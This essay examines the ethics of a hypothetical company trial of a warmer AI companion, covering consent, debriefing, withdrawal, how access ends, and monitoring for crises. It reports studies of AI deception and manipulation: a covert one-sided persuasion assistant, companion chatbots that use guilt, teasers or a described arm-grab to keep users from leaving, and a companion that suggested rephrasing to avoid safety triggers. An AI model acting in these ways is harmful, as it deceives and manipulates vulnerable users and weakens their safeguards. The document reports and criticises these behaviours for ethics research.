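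In an earlier pilot on the same platform, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned the 4,423 people who had enrolled to one of two assistants for nine days in July 2026. One argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. The one-sided assistant was instructed never to reveal its aim, though it had to drop the argument if a user showed distress. It shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Eight weeks after the survey that measured this shift, people who had used it were still slightly less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The pilot left some people with a slanted picture of the evidence on a health question. A short message could have corrected it, but the paper mentions none.

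### Does debriefing repair deception about a bond?

Debriefing has to correct participants' false beliefs, and it should also leave them feeling no worse than before the study. These aims would hardly have conflicted after the social media pilot, because few people mind learning that a chatbot gave them one side of an argument. But when the false belief is about a friend, the correction itself hurts. One participant in the romance-scam study had briefly suspected the truth, but let the AI talk them out of it. After the reveal, the participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

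Gressel and colleagues report no adverse events, but this is weak evidence about how the reveal affected participants. The researchers screened messages for signs of distress during the week of chats, and participants learned the truth afterwards, from a survey that gave them a contact for questions or concerns. A debriefing in an exit survey also misses everyone who leaves early, unless the researchers send it separately. In this study, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled left before the end.

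It is also hard to find out from participants whether they minded being deceived. Once they knew that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 could identify it, although nearly all of those who had expressed doubts during the week had concluded that their partner was human. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew all along. Participants who misremember in this way may also understate how much the deception hurt.

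Yun and colleagues took more care over the reveal. An interviewer went through each participant's chats with them, then showed them excerpts from other people's chats, and finally Day's profile of them, its memories and its goals for each conversation. Some participants felt empowered by this, while others were disenchanted. Afterwards, 12 of the 22 wanted controls, such as a way to stop Day from probing when they were tired. This method gives people time to react with someone there who can answer them, but the invented company would need nearly 2,700 hours to interview all 4,000 participants this way. It could instead show each participant a page explaining which version they had and how the two differed, and offer a call to anyone who wants one.

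Debriefing can't undo what participants have already done because of the bond. A participant who confided in a supposed friend can have the transcript deleted, but they have still confided in someone who didn't exist. Debriefing is therefore a poor remedy for a false belief about a relationship, though it works well for false beliefs about facts.

To decide what it may withhold, the company should write the debriefing before the trial starts and show it to some users who won't take part. If participants already know that there are two versions, "you had the warmer one" only gives them a detail they knew was missing, but if they never knew about the trial, the debriefing would make them see the whole month differently. The consent form should include anything that would change a person's view of the relationship in this way.

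### When a participant takes the trial for therapy

Even an honest consent form fails if participants misread it. In one common misreading, which research ethicists call the therapeutic misconception, a participant believes that the researchers chose the treatment for his or her own good, when they assigned it at random under a study plan. Yun and colleagues use the term for a related mistake, in which users overestimate what a chatbot can do for them.

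In the invented trial, a lonely user gets a companion that suddenly takes more interest in them, along with a weekly questionnaire about loneliness. The user could naturally conclude that somebody has noticed the loneliness and is treating it, although the UK trial of warmth gives no reason to expect a treatment effect. They might then put off seeing a doctor, or report feeling desperate on a questionnaire because they believe someone will read it that evening.

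A sentence saying that the trial isn't therapy helps, but people skim. Before the final button, the company could ask participants who decides which version they get and what happens if they write that they are in crisis. Anyone who answers that the company picks the version to suit them, or who expects a reply the company doesn't plan to send, should reread the explanation and try again. The questions take a minute, and the company also learns how many people misunderstood.

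### Asking again halfway through

Participants consent on the first day, before they have met the warmer companion. Attachment grew over the month in the UK trial, so a participant may be noticeably more attached by the third week than when they agreed. Participants can also lose sight of what they were told about a study. Yun and colleagues told theirs that others might read the chats, and to talk as though in a coffee shop where anyone could overhear. Yet one participant told Day things about her relationship that she kept from her friends, and said that it could take her secrets "to the grave". She may only have meant that her friends wouldn't find out, but the remark suggests she wasn't talking as though others could overhear.

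These are good reasons to ask again after two weeks. Yun and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they went back to participants for approval of the excerpts they wanted to publish. Velez and colleagues describe a single consent at the start, which covered both the social media pilot and the eight weeks of covert argument. The Common Rule doesn't require researchers to renew consent on a schedule, but it does require them, where appropriate, to promise to tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. A company that runs its trial in waves will have such findings by the time the second wave starts.

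One objection to asking for consent a second time is that people will drop out, perhaps more from one arm than the other. The company can limit the damage by continuing to send questionnaires to those who leave, if they agree, and by analysing everyone in the arm they were first randomly assigned to. A harder objection to answer is that people whose judgement the bond has already affected will simply say yes again. Asking can't fully solve this, but the company can show people their first-day answers next to their latest ones, so that they have more to go on than their feelings about the companion. It can also ask on the first day what they would want to happen if their dependence rose sharply. A further problem is how freely an attached person can then leave.

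### A consent text for the invented trial

The core of the form could read as follows.

> We are inviting you to join a study of how a warmer version of your companion affects loneliness and dependence. We may make more money if people use the warmer version more. You don't have to join, and if you say no, your companion stays as it is. The study lasts four weeks. Chance decides whether you keep the current version or get the warmer one; we do not choose it to suit you. We designed the warmer version to talk more about "itself", ask more personal questions and tell you that it looks forward to hearing from you. When the study ends, we will tell you which version you had. Every week we will ask how lonely you feel and how much you need your companion. Researchers will see your answers and how often you use the app, but they will not read your conversations. You may become more attached than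 you want to be, see less of other people, or feel upset when the study ends. In a study of another chatbot, about 4 more people in every 100 came to miss it more while enjoying it less when it was warm than when it was cold. We don't know whether the risk is higher for people who already have a companion. This is not therapy, and we do not expect it to improve your health. Please keep up any treatment you are having. For urgent help, please call the numbers at the top of every page instead of using the questionnaires. You can leave at any time in the settings and keep your companion. After two weeks we will ask whether you want to go on. If you have a complaint, you can contact the ethics board, which does not work for us.

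The full form would also have to explain how long the company keeps the data and what it offers people who come to harm. The paragraph about attachment will put some people off, so the company will be tempted to soften it. The people who decline because of it may be those most worried about their own dependence, and losing them has the same drawback as screening out lonely users. The company should account for their absence when it interprets the results, but that absence doesn't justify hiding the risk from participants.

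## Can an attached participant leave freely, and what is owed at the end?

Under the consent text for the invented trial, participants can leave at any time and keep their companion. The right to leave is standard. The Common Rule lets people stop without a penalty and without losing any benefit they would otherwise have had. The promise about the companion is vague, because the app now has two versions of it and the company hasn't specified which one a leaver keeps. If someone in the warmer arm quits in week three and gets the old version back, they lose the companion they have just grown attached to, and the loss is greater the more the trial has affected them.

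Academic researchers often lend people a chatbot, so participants who quit can lose it altogether. Payment can add to the pressure to stay. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks, and 91% of the people who began the conversations took part in the final session. Low dropout is good for the analysis, but we can't tell from it how many people stayed reluctantly. Weekly bonuses add fairly little pressure, since someone who quits midweek loses only that week's bonus. A single payment at the end would be worse, because a participant who was doing badly in week four would have to give up a month's pay to leave. The invented company should pay for each questionnaire as it arrives.

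The UK trial also had a weekly task in which participants discussed with the chatbot whether they were willing to continue the study. The researchers list this task among their tests of the AI's influence on people and plan to report the results separately. The results will be useful because, if a warm chatbot makes people more willing to stay, attachment directly weakens the right to withdraw. But a task like this involves the chatbot in the decision that participants most need to make without it.

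### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Many companion apps already interfere with a smaller decision, ending a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of them, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye is therefore a useful signal to a company that an engaged user is about to leave.

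The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app, and two people classified the 1,200 replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. (The abstract gives 43% and calls the farewells real, although the "user" was a language model.) The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can evidently avoid them.

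To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could then press an "End Conversation" button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid for the extra time but didn't mention this beforehand, so nobody stayed for the money. In a later study, 1,137 other people read one of the replies without chatting and rated how likely they would be to quit an app that used it. The comparison reply in that study was a blander "Okay. That's all for now."

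| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Readers' intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye (comparison) | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
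| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. The paper reports an increase of up to 14 times, which is so large partly because people did almost nothing after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective reply kept them for another 82 seconds. They weren't staying because they enjoyed it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite. For example, one person offered to come back after 8 p.m. when the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm.

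The teaser in the last row worries me less for its 82 seconds than for its low cost to the company.

Readers were no more likely to say they would quit over the teaser than over a neutral goodbye. A company that ran A/B tests on time in the app and on cancellations would therefore choose the teaser and see no problem in either measure.

These participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so it does not need a bond to work. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that appeals to a companion's distress will work better on attached users, who would feel responsible for the companion and reluctant to lose its comfort. That prediction has not been tested, and guilt did not explain why people stayed with Jessie. Even so, the effect on people who have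 just met a chatbot is a poor guide to the effect on someone who has talked to a companion every night for two years.

### May a trial assign people to a chatbot that discourages leaving?

The argument for allowing these experiments is that the replies are already on the market and only an experiment can show what they do. In a single chat with an unfamiliar chatbot, they delay most people by about a minute. An ethics board approved the experiments with Jessie, which seems reasonable, though they weren't painless for everyone. One participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot reminded them of a partner who had threatened suicide if they left, and of another who had hit them. A board should expect a large sample to include people who have left violent partners, and should ask whether the study needs the reply in which the chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm.

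A four-week trial with attached users is harder to defend. Someone who can't get away from a chat at midnight loses sleep, and the same may happen the next night. Trouble ending a chat leaves the right to withdraw intact only if leaving the study is a separate process. A participant who has had enough may well just tell the companion, and then the chatbot being tested is what responds to the request to withdraw.

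An acceptable trial therefore needs an exit that the chatbot can't influence. The company should put a button for leaving the study on every screen, outside the chat. If a user tells the companion that they want to leave the study, the software should replace the companion's reply with a plain link to that exit. One confirmation is enough, and it shouldn't mention the companion. (In the experiment with Jessie, the button appeared only after the manipulative reply, and a pop-up then asked participants whether they were sure they wanted to end the conversation "with Jessie".) Participants who leave should receive their pay to date without having to give a reason.

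With such an exit, a board could approve short experiments on volunteers who are new to the chatbot. For attached users, it is better to work with an app that already uses manipulative farewells and randomly remove them for some users. This gives the same comparison without putting anyone under more pressure than before. The invented company isn't studying farewells, but its warmer version tells users that it looks forward to hearing from them, which is a mild form of the same tactic when it comes in reply to a goodbye. The company should give both versions the same short, friendly goodbye so that farewells can't explain any difference in dependence.

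### What people go through when they lose a companion

Participants who want to stay lose the chatbot when the trial ends. Most of the evidence on such losses comes from cases where companies closed or changed their products.

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023 after giving users about a week's notice, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, who studied the closure, heard from dozens of users and told Scientific American that many were clearly struggling. Others were only disappointed, as Syracuse University reports, and many turned to online forums for support. How people coped depended partly on what they thought the companion was. Some believed its personality could be moved to another service and tried to "reincarnate" it there, while others thought it was tied to the app and mourned its loss as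 a death.

People can grieve a companion that changes without disappearing. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, and many users felt that their companion had become a stranger. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the removal as a natural experiment because the company changed everyone's companion at once, for reasons unrelated to how any user was feeling. A 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarizes, compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. Sadness and language suggesting poor mental health increased, and the reaction was stronger than when ChatGPT moved to GPT-5. The researchers also asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to mourn their companion more than anything else except a pet, but they didn't expect its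 loss to be much more disappointing than the loss of other technologies. This suggests grief rather than ordinary annoyance with a product. However, the reaction on Reddit may partly reflect the loss of a feature that people had paid for, and the survey recorded only how users expected to feel after a loss.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, from only 381 accounts, over nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were more likely to mention users' rights. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to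 classify 61,846 posts from August to March, and found that people objected to the way OpenAI managed the change as well as to the loss. Neither study can show how common grief was, because people who didn't mind had no reason to use the hashtag.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) studies a group closer to the population that matters here. In a Reddit community for people with AI partners, coping with model updates and loss made up 16.73% of the discussion. The invented company will change the chatbot's manner twice for the 2,000 people in its warmer arm, at the start and end of the trial. They will have had only four weeks with the new manner and will know the end date in advance, so most of them should take the second change better than Replika's users did. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint among the features that make companions harmful, and a trial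 at least has an endpoint.

### Four ways to end a trial

| Ending | Main advantage | Main drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cut-off | Exposure stops at once | Nobody can prepare | Qwen's companions in China |
| Announced ending with a goodbye | People can prepare and take their leave | The goodbye itself may hurt | Kirk and colleagues |
| Tapering | Each change is small | Exposure lasts longer, and cooling may feel like rejection | Proposals only |
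| Continued access | Nobody loses anything yet | Exposure lasts longer, and a later loss may be worse | Replika, which participants could keep using after the Princeton trial |

No study has randomly assigned people to different ways of ending a chatbot relationship, so the choice between them rests on indirect evidence. Something close to a natural comparison occurred in China in July 2026, when new rules banned services that "induce emotional dependence". Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that Alibaba's Qwen ended its companion feature the same day, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app. Nobody measured how the two groups fared. The Doubao users Sixth Tone interviewed found little comfort in moving. One gave up because the new app showed advertisements and her characters kept slipping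 out of role. Another paid for a new copy of a chatbot based on her ex-boyfriend, although she had found the original addictive.

Researchers sometimes end access to a chatbot as soon as a study finishes, as a way to protect participants. In *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 12 international students talked for two weeks to a chatbot that played their own belongings, such as a pair of boots. The team ended access immediately afterwards and lists this among its measures to protect the students' well-being. That was reasonable for a chatbot with scripted replies, especially as the researchers met each student halfway through and again at the end. It would be a poor model for a company that switches off a companion for thousands of people it never meets.

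Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial could say goodbye to the chatbot, but doing so was much more likely to make them feel worse if they had the coldest version. If goodbyes were about as common in that arm as overall, roughly 25 people in it felt worse afterwards. Perhaps a formal reply to a heartfelt goodbye felt like a snub. A closing message can therefore be too cold as well as too clingy, and the company should write and test it before the trial.

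After the goodbye, the researchers followed an off-boarding protocol, explaining the study's aims and offering resources on relationships with AI. Participants also received educational material every week, and 93.2% agreed that they enjoyed the study. But the four-week trial's measurements end with that final session, so they can't show whether people missed the chatbot a week later. The invented company should send follow-up questionnaires two weeks and two months after the end.

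Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) make the most detailed proposals for safer endings in *"Death" of a Chatbot*. They used a language model to search 307,717 Reddit posts for accounts of companions that had ended or changed, and analysed about 800 themselves. People who thought the loss was reversible tended to keep trying to repair the companion. One repeatedly rebuilt it from saved conversations and described "this cyclical sequence of pain". People who thought the loss was final more often looked back on it and moved on. According to the abstract, people who ended the relationship themselves found more closure, but the paper's table of common patterns lists repeated repair attempts for them too.

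Poonsiriwong and colleagues derive four principles from this. A company should make an ending explicit, so that users don't wonder whether the companion might return. It should help them turn to other activities instead of brooding, mark roleplay clearly as fiction and practice, and encourage them to use what they have learned with other people. Practical suggestions include advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and readable copies of old chats. They illustrate the principles with mock-ups, such as a cloud-shaped companion with a built-in lifespan, but haven't shown that any of them reduces distress.

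The advice about finality is the most useful for a trial, and companies have often done the opposite. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, and Replika restored some erotic roleplay for paying users, as *AI Gossip* (2025) notes. Both decisions relieved people at the time, but users may also have learned from them that an ending is negotiable. Researchers should state the trial's end date in the consent form and keep to it. Copies of old chats are a harder case, because people can use them to remember a companion or to keep rebuilding it. The conversations are the participants' own, so the company should offer copies and leave the choice to them.

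### Should participants keep the warmer version?

Drug trials provide an argument for continued access. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, calls for plans to let participants keep a treatment that has proved beneficial and that they still need. Participants took the risk of testing the treatment, so it would be unfair to take it away once it works. A participant in the warmer arm could similarly argue that the company gave them a companion they love and used their answers to improve its product, so it would be unfair to take the companion away.

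But the case for letting participants keep a drug after a trial depends on the drug benefiting them, and a month with a warm chatbot brought no measurable improvement in mental health in the UK trial. Wanting to keep the chatbot isn't evidence of benefit either, because the trial tests whether warmth creates that wish. If participants could keep the warmer version because they had become attached to it, those with the strongest signs of possible harm would have the best claim to continue using it.

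The waves make this worse. If each wave starts when the previous one ends, the first participants would have to wait another 12 weeks for the last wave to finish. Those who kept the warmer version would by then have had it for at least 16 weeks instead of four. If the results were bad, the company would have to take it away after they had had more time to grow attached. If the results were good, the company could release the warmer version to everyone, and early participants who hadn't kept it would have gone without it for a few months.

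The way doctors handle dependence is a better model. When a drug is hard to stop, they often reduce the dose gradually rather than prescribe it indefinitely. With Kirk and colleagues' multiplier, researchers could easily reduce a chatbot's warmth in steps, whereas a company that relies on written instructions would have to draft intermediate versions. The company should tell users what is happening, because they could feel rejected if their companion became colder for no apparent reason. It should also wait until after the final questionnaire to start the taper, so that the change doesn't affect the comparison.

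The invented company could therefore remind everyone of the end date a week ahead. After the last questionnaire, it could let people in the warmer arm return to the current version at once or over a further week. Their companion should keep its name and its memory of the month, so that only its manner changes. Anyone who is badly distressed should be able to talk to a person, who could slow the taper. People who leave the trial early should also be able to choose between an immediate and a gradual return. They would still miss the remaining days with the warmer version, but they would lose nothing they could have kept by staying to the end.

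## How should participants be watched during a trial?

A company can help a distressed participant only if someone notices the distress. The best-documented ways of noticing it come from trials of therapy chatbots, where researchers expected some participants to be in danger.

### Two therapy trials

Therabot is a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), researchers randomly assigned 210 adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT or a game would have worked as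 well.

In the trial Hepburn describes in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) searched the chats for signs of crisis. When it found any, a flashing button offered emergency services and crisis lines, and a member of staff called or texted the participant. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a bad reply, such as one that gave medical advice. Participants sent about 27,000 messages, so staff intervened roughly once per thousand. This happened even though the researchers had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, so screening evidently doesn't remove the need to watch participants.

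Accounts differ on whether staff read Therabot's replies before participants did. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a syndicated New York Times story, a human reviewed every message before it went out. National Elf Service, summarizing the paper, describes staff supervising replies "post-transmission" and contacting participants to correct bad ones, and Hepburn gives a similar account. The second version is almost certainly right, because staff would have had no reason to correct a reply they had already blocked, and participants often wrote in the middle of the night.

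Participants could therefore have acted on bad advice before the correction arrived. A Vermont law signed in June 2026 aims to prevent this by requiring a licensed professional to check any mental health advice that an AI writes before the patient sees it (Valley News, 2026). Under such a rule, people who talk to a companion all evening would have to wait for replies to be checked, so they could no longer chat in real time.

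The developers of Woebot, another therapy chatbot, used software to check messages before anyone saw a reply. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) had 160 adults spend two weeks using either a version with generative AI or an older version with scripted replies. If a message suggested that a user intended to harm themselves or others, the software offered helplines instead of passing the message to the language model. Other filters checked what the model wrote.

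After the trial, the researchers read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their rules, such as the ban on medical advice. The closest to a bad reply was one telling a hungover user that drinking can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The researchers recorded no serious adverse events and attributed no adverse events of any kind to the app. But only 81 people used the generative version, so the true rate of serious events could be as high as about 1 in 27. The model also worked within set exercises, so the trial is weak evidence about a companion that will discuss anything.

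Companion trials have generally used lighter safeguards. The UK trial of warmth had weekly debriefs and the button for reporting harm, which ended the session and alerted Kirk and colleagues. Participants reported only technical faults. Perhaps nobody came to harm, but someone growing too fond of a chatbot may not think to press the button. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial answered weekly surveys, which can protect people only if someone reads the answers during the trial.

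Light monitoring is easier to defend when volunteers chat with an unfamiliar bot for a few minutes a day. The hypothetical company's users are already attached to their companion, and some will be lonely or mildly depressed, so its trial needs safeguards closer to the clinical ones.

### What counts as an adverse event?

Researchers disagree about whether the Therabot trial had any adverse events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, which reports a pilot of a therapy chatbot for students, describes the trial as having none. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, count Therabot's inappropriate medical advice as adverse events. None of the 21 studies they reviewed defined the term, and only the Therabot and Woebot trials had a formal process for monitoring adverse events.

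In drug trials, an adverse event is any "untoward medical occurrence" during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it. Researchers then classify each event in several ways:

- Seriousness depends on the consequences. Death, danger to life, a hospital stay and lasting disability all count as serious.
- Severity is about intensity. A severe headache is usually not a serious event.
- Expectedness is whether the event fits what researchers already knew about the treatment.
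- Relatedness is how likely it is that the treatment caused the event.

Trials of digital treatments often skip these steps. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) examined 23 trials and found that only six reported any adverse events in their main results. In several others, participants had dropped out for reasons that looked like adverse events, but the researchers hadn't counted them. The company should therefore ask everyone who leaves whether the companion had anything to do with it, and make clear that they needn't answer.

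To judge whether an adverse event is related to the treatment, Gómez Bergin and colleagues recommend checking whether it followed use of the treatment, whether the person had the same problem before, and what the person thinks caused it. If a participant stops sleeping in week two, for example, the company would check whether late-night chats came first and whether she slept well before the trial. For common problems, comparing the trial's arms works better. If 60 of 500 people with the warmer version lose sleep and 40 of 500 with the current one do, the best estimate is 20 extra cases, though nobody can tell which ones they are.

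The standard list of serious adverse events was made for drug trials, and it would miss many of the harms people fear from companion chatbots. Dependence develops gradually and rarely puts anyone in hospital. Someone who sees less of their friends may still feel they had a pleasant month. A person with a delusion about the chatbot is unlikely to report it as a problem, because they believe it.

In therapy trials, signs of attachment can count as success. The Star reported that some Therabot users messaged the chatbot throughout the day "just to check in", and several said they loved it. Jacobson sees the bond as an asset as long as the chatbot keeps appropriate boundaries. That may be right for a treatment with a clinical goal, but in a trial of dependence the same behaviour could be an early warning of dependence.

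The company will have to write its own list of harms to watch for before the trial. Gómez Bergin and colleagues describe a useful method called a "dark logic" model, in which researchers set out how a treatment is meant to work and then look for ways the same mechanism could do harm. The warmer companion is meant to make users feel cared for, so it might also lead them to cancel plans with friends to chat. The list could include cancelled plans, several nights of lost sleep in a week, and repeated failed attempts to cut down on chatting.

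Delusions need a more careful definition. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who spent a month with warm chatbots rated AI about 5 points higher than people with cold ones did, on a 100-point measure of whether it is really conscious. That is a striking difference after a month, but plenty of healthy people believe that AI might be conscious. The company should count a belief as an adverse event when it leads to danger or serious disruption, such as a user quitting a job because they think the companion has chosen them for a mission.

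### Four ways to notice trouble

| Method | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report, by button or questionnaire | Harm that people hide or don't recognise, and anything between questionnaires | Participants' time, and staff to read the answers promptly |
| Keyword alarms | Indirect wording | False alarms from figures of speech |
| Automated classifiers | Some bad replies by the chatbot, and slow changes over weeks | Staff time to check the alarms |
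| Human reading of all chats | Anything outside the chat or between readings | The most staff time and the greatest loss of privacy |

Self-report suits slow changes, and the company already plans weekly questionnaires. *Chat- and internet-based cognitive–behavioural therapy in treatment of adolescent depression* reports a trial in which researchers gave participants a weekly depression questionnaire and immediately contacted anyone who had become significantly worse. But someone who becomes desperate the day after filling in the questionnaire won't be asked again for six days.

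Keyword alarms are quick, but they can miss distress expressed in other words. In mid-2025, Hepburn typed a sentence about "thoughts of not wanting to be here" into several chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude offered a crisis line, but the companion app Character.AI did not show its usual safety message, apparently because the sentence contained no trigger words. The companion had suggested that users could avoid the trigger by rephrasing their thoughts.

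Classifiers built on language models handle indirect wording much better. Szoke's *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* describes ASTRA, a monitor that uses GPT-5 to read whole conversations. Clinicians wrote 100 test conversations, and about half of the risky behaviour in them was subtle. ASTRA found every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms, but it missed about a quarter of those in which the chatbot responded badly to such signs. Real conversations may also be harder to judge than the test ones.

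Human readers can understand a joke or a long history, but they need time. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, staff read the chats two or three times a week to look for harmful suggestions. That is frequent enough to catch a chatbot that keeps giving bad advice, but much too slow for a suicidal user. Staff in the invented trial would also have more than a million messages to read, plus the replies, if its 4,000 participants each sent as many as the average Therabot user.

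The company has to test whichever alarms it chooses. The student pilot's chatbot was set up to flag any mention of self-harm or abuse, but it sent no alerts. This could mean nobody was in trouble or the alarm didn't work. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite another chatbot that answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance. Before each wave, the company's staff should pose as users in crisis and check that the alarm reaches a person.

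### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the 1,000 participants in a wave each have one conversation a day, or 7,000 a week, and seven of these conversations show signs of a real crisis. A classifier flags all seven but also wrongly flags 5% of the others.

false alarms = 6,993 × 0.05 ≈ 350

share of alarms that are real = 7 / (7 + 350) ≈ 2%

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, only one alarm in 51 is real, because ordinary conversations outnumber crises by about a thousand to one. ASTRA got a perfect score in testing, but only 79 of its test conversations contained no signs of self-harm by the user, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. Even at 1%, there would be 70 false alarms a week, and one alarm in 11 would be real.

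In the Woebot trial, the software flagged roughly one exchange in a thousand, yet over two weeks it flagged 20 of the 81 people in the generative arm at least once. The researchers had excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or a recent attempt, and they recorded no serious adverse events, so many of the flags were probably false, though some may have reflected real distress that passed.

False alarms take up staff time and can upset participants. Jacobson told Hepburn that Therabot's classifier sometimes flagged people who talked about death but had no intention of acting on it. A user who makes a dark joke to a companion chatbot and gets a phone call from a stranger may stop confiding in anyone. The response should therefore depend on how sure the company is. The app can show crisis numbers after every alarm, since this does little harm if the alarm is false. A trained person can then read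 the flagged passage and call the user only if it is worrying. Olisaeloka and colleagues favour this kind of triage because they doubt that staff could review every message outside a trial.

Checking 357 alarms a week at ten minutes each would take about 60 hours, which a company of this size can staff for a few months. The same checks for all two million users would need about 3,000 full-time staff. The company might therefore run a well-supervised trial, find few serious harms, and then release the warmer version without the staff who had kept the number low. The Therabot researchers caution that without clinicians' oversight, generative chatbots can become dangerous to users in a crisis (Dartmouth, *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, 2026). The company should report how often its staff stepped in, as Heinz and colleagues did, so that readers can judge how much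 those interventions contributed to the trial's safety record.

### Who may read the chats?

The conversations a safety team most needs to see are also the most private. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100, well above the other measures of attachment. People who discussed their emotional lives were more comfortable sharing such thoughts than people who debated policy, and the gap more than doubled over the month.

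Removing names from chat logs gives participants only limited protection. Heinz told Valley News that someone reading the Therabot chats could probably still work out who the participants were. Only approved researchers can see the chats, and the team has never used them for training. Companion chats also contain private details about partners and friends who never agreed to be in a study.

A reasonable compromise is to let software scan participants' chats and let a small team read only the flagged passages, with a few messages on either side for context. The team should work separately from the product's designers, and nobody should reuse the passages for training or marketing. There is a good argument against reading everything, since users confided in a companion, not in the company's staff, and they are adults who manage without a safety team outside the trial. That argument is less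 convincing against checking for acute danger, because the company is adding a risk that users wouldn't otherwise face.

The company in the invented trial promises in its consent text that researchers will not read conversations, so it would have to change that sentence before the first wave. Some people will then decline to take part or hold back in their conversations, and the safety team may miss the disclosures it is looking for.

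The company also has to watch both arms equally closely, or it will find more problems in the arm it watches more. Even then, the number of alarms is a poor measure of harm. Kirk and colleagues found that people were slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts with warm chatbots than with cold ones, so participants in the warmer arm could set off more alarms without having more crises. The company should therefore compare the arms on questionnaire results and on adverse events that staff have confirmed.

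### What researchers owe someone in crisis

Once an alarm alerts the company that a user may be suicidal, the company has a duty to act. This gives it an incentive not to monitor users, so that it can say it didn't know. But choosing not to monitor them is hard to excuse when the company has changed the companion to test whether people become dependent on it. An ethics board should ask what the researchers could reasonably have noticed, as well as what they did notice.

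The duty requires staff who are available when participants need them. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, Heinz concluded from the Therabot trial that a study team has to be ready to intervene, "possibly right away". Companion users are likely to write at night too. If nobody is on duty at 3 a.m., the app has to show this along with the crisis numbers, because someone who believes help is coming may not call anyone else.

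The company also has to decide whether the chatbot keeps talking after an alarm. Some therapy chatbots block further use, while Therabot continues even if the user won't answer a call from staff. Jacobson's reason is that people should keep something they are already willing to use. This seems even more important for a companion, since cutting off an attached user would punish them for admitting they were in trouble. But the warmer version is untested and might agree too readily with someone who feels hopeless. After an alarm, both versions should switch to the same crisis replies, which clinicians have tested beforehand, and keep the conversation open while a person checks the alarm.

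## When should a participant, an arm or a whole trial be stopped?

After staff have helped a participant through a crisis, the company still has to decide whether she should keep using the warmer companion. It also has to decide whether to stop the warmer arm or the whole trial, and each decision requires different evidence. A participant's own answers can show that she is getting worse, but only a comparison of the arms can show whether the warmer version is the cause. Stopping the whole trial makes sense when a problem affects both arms, for instance if the crisis alarms aren't reaching anyone.

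### Taking one person off the warmer version

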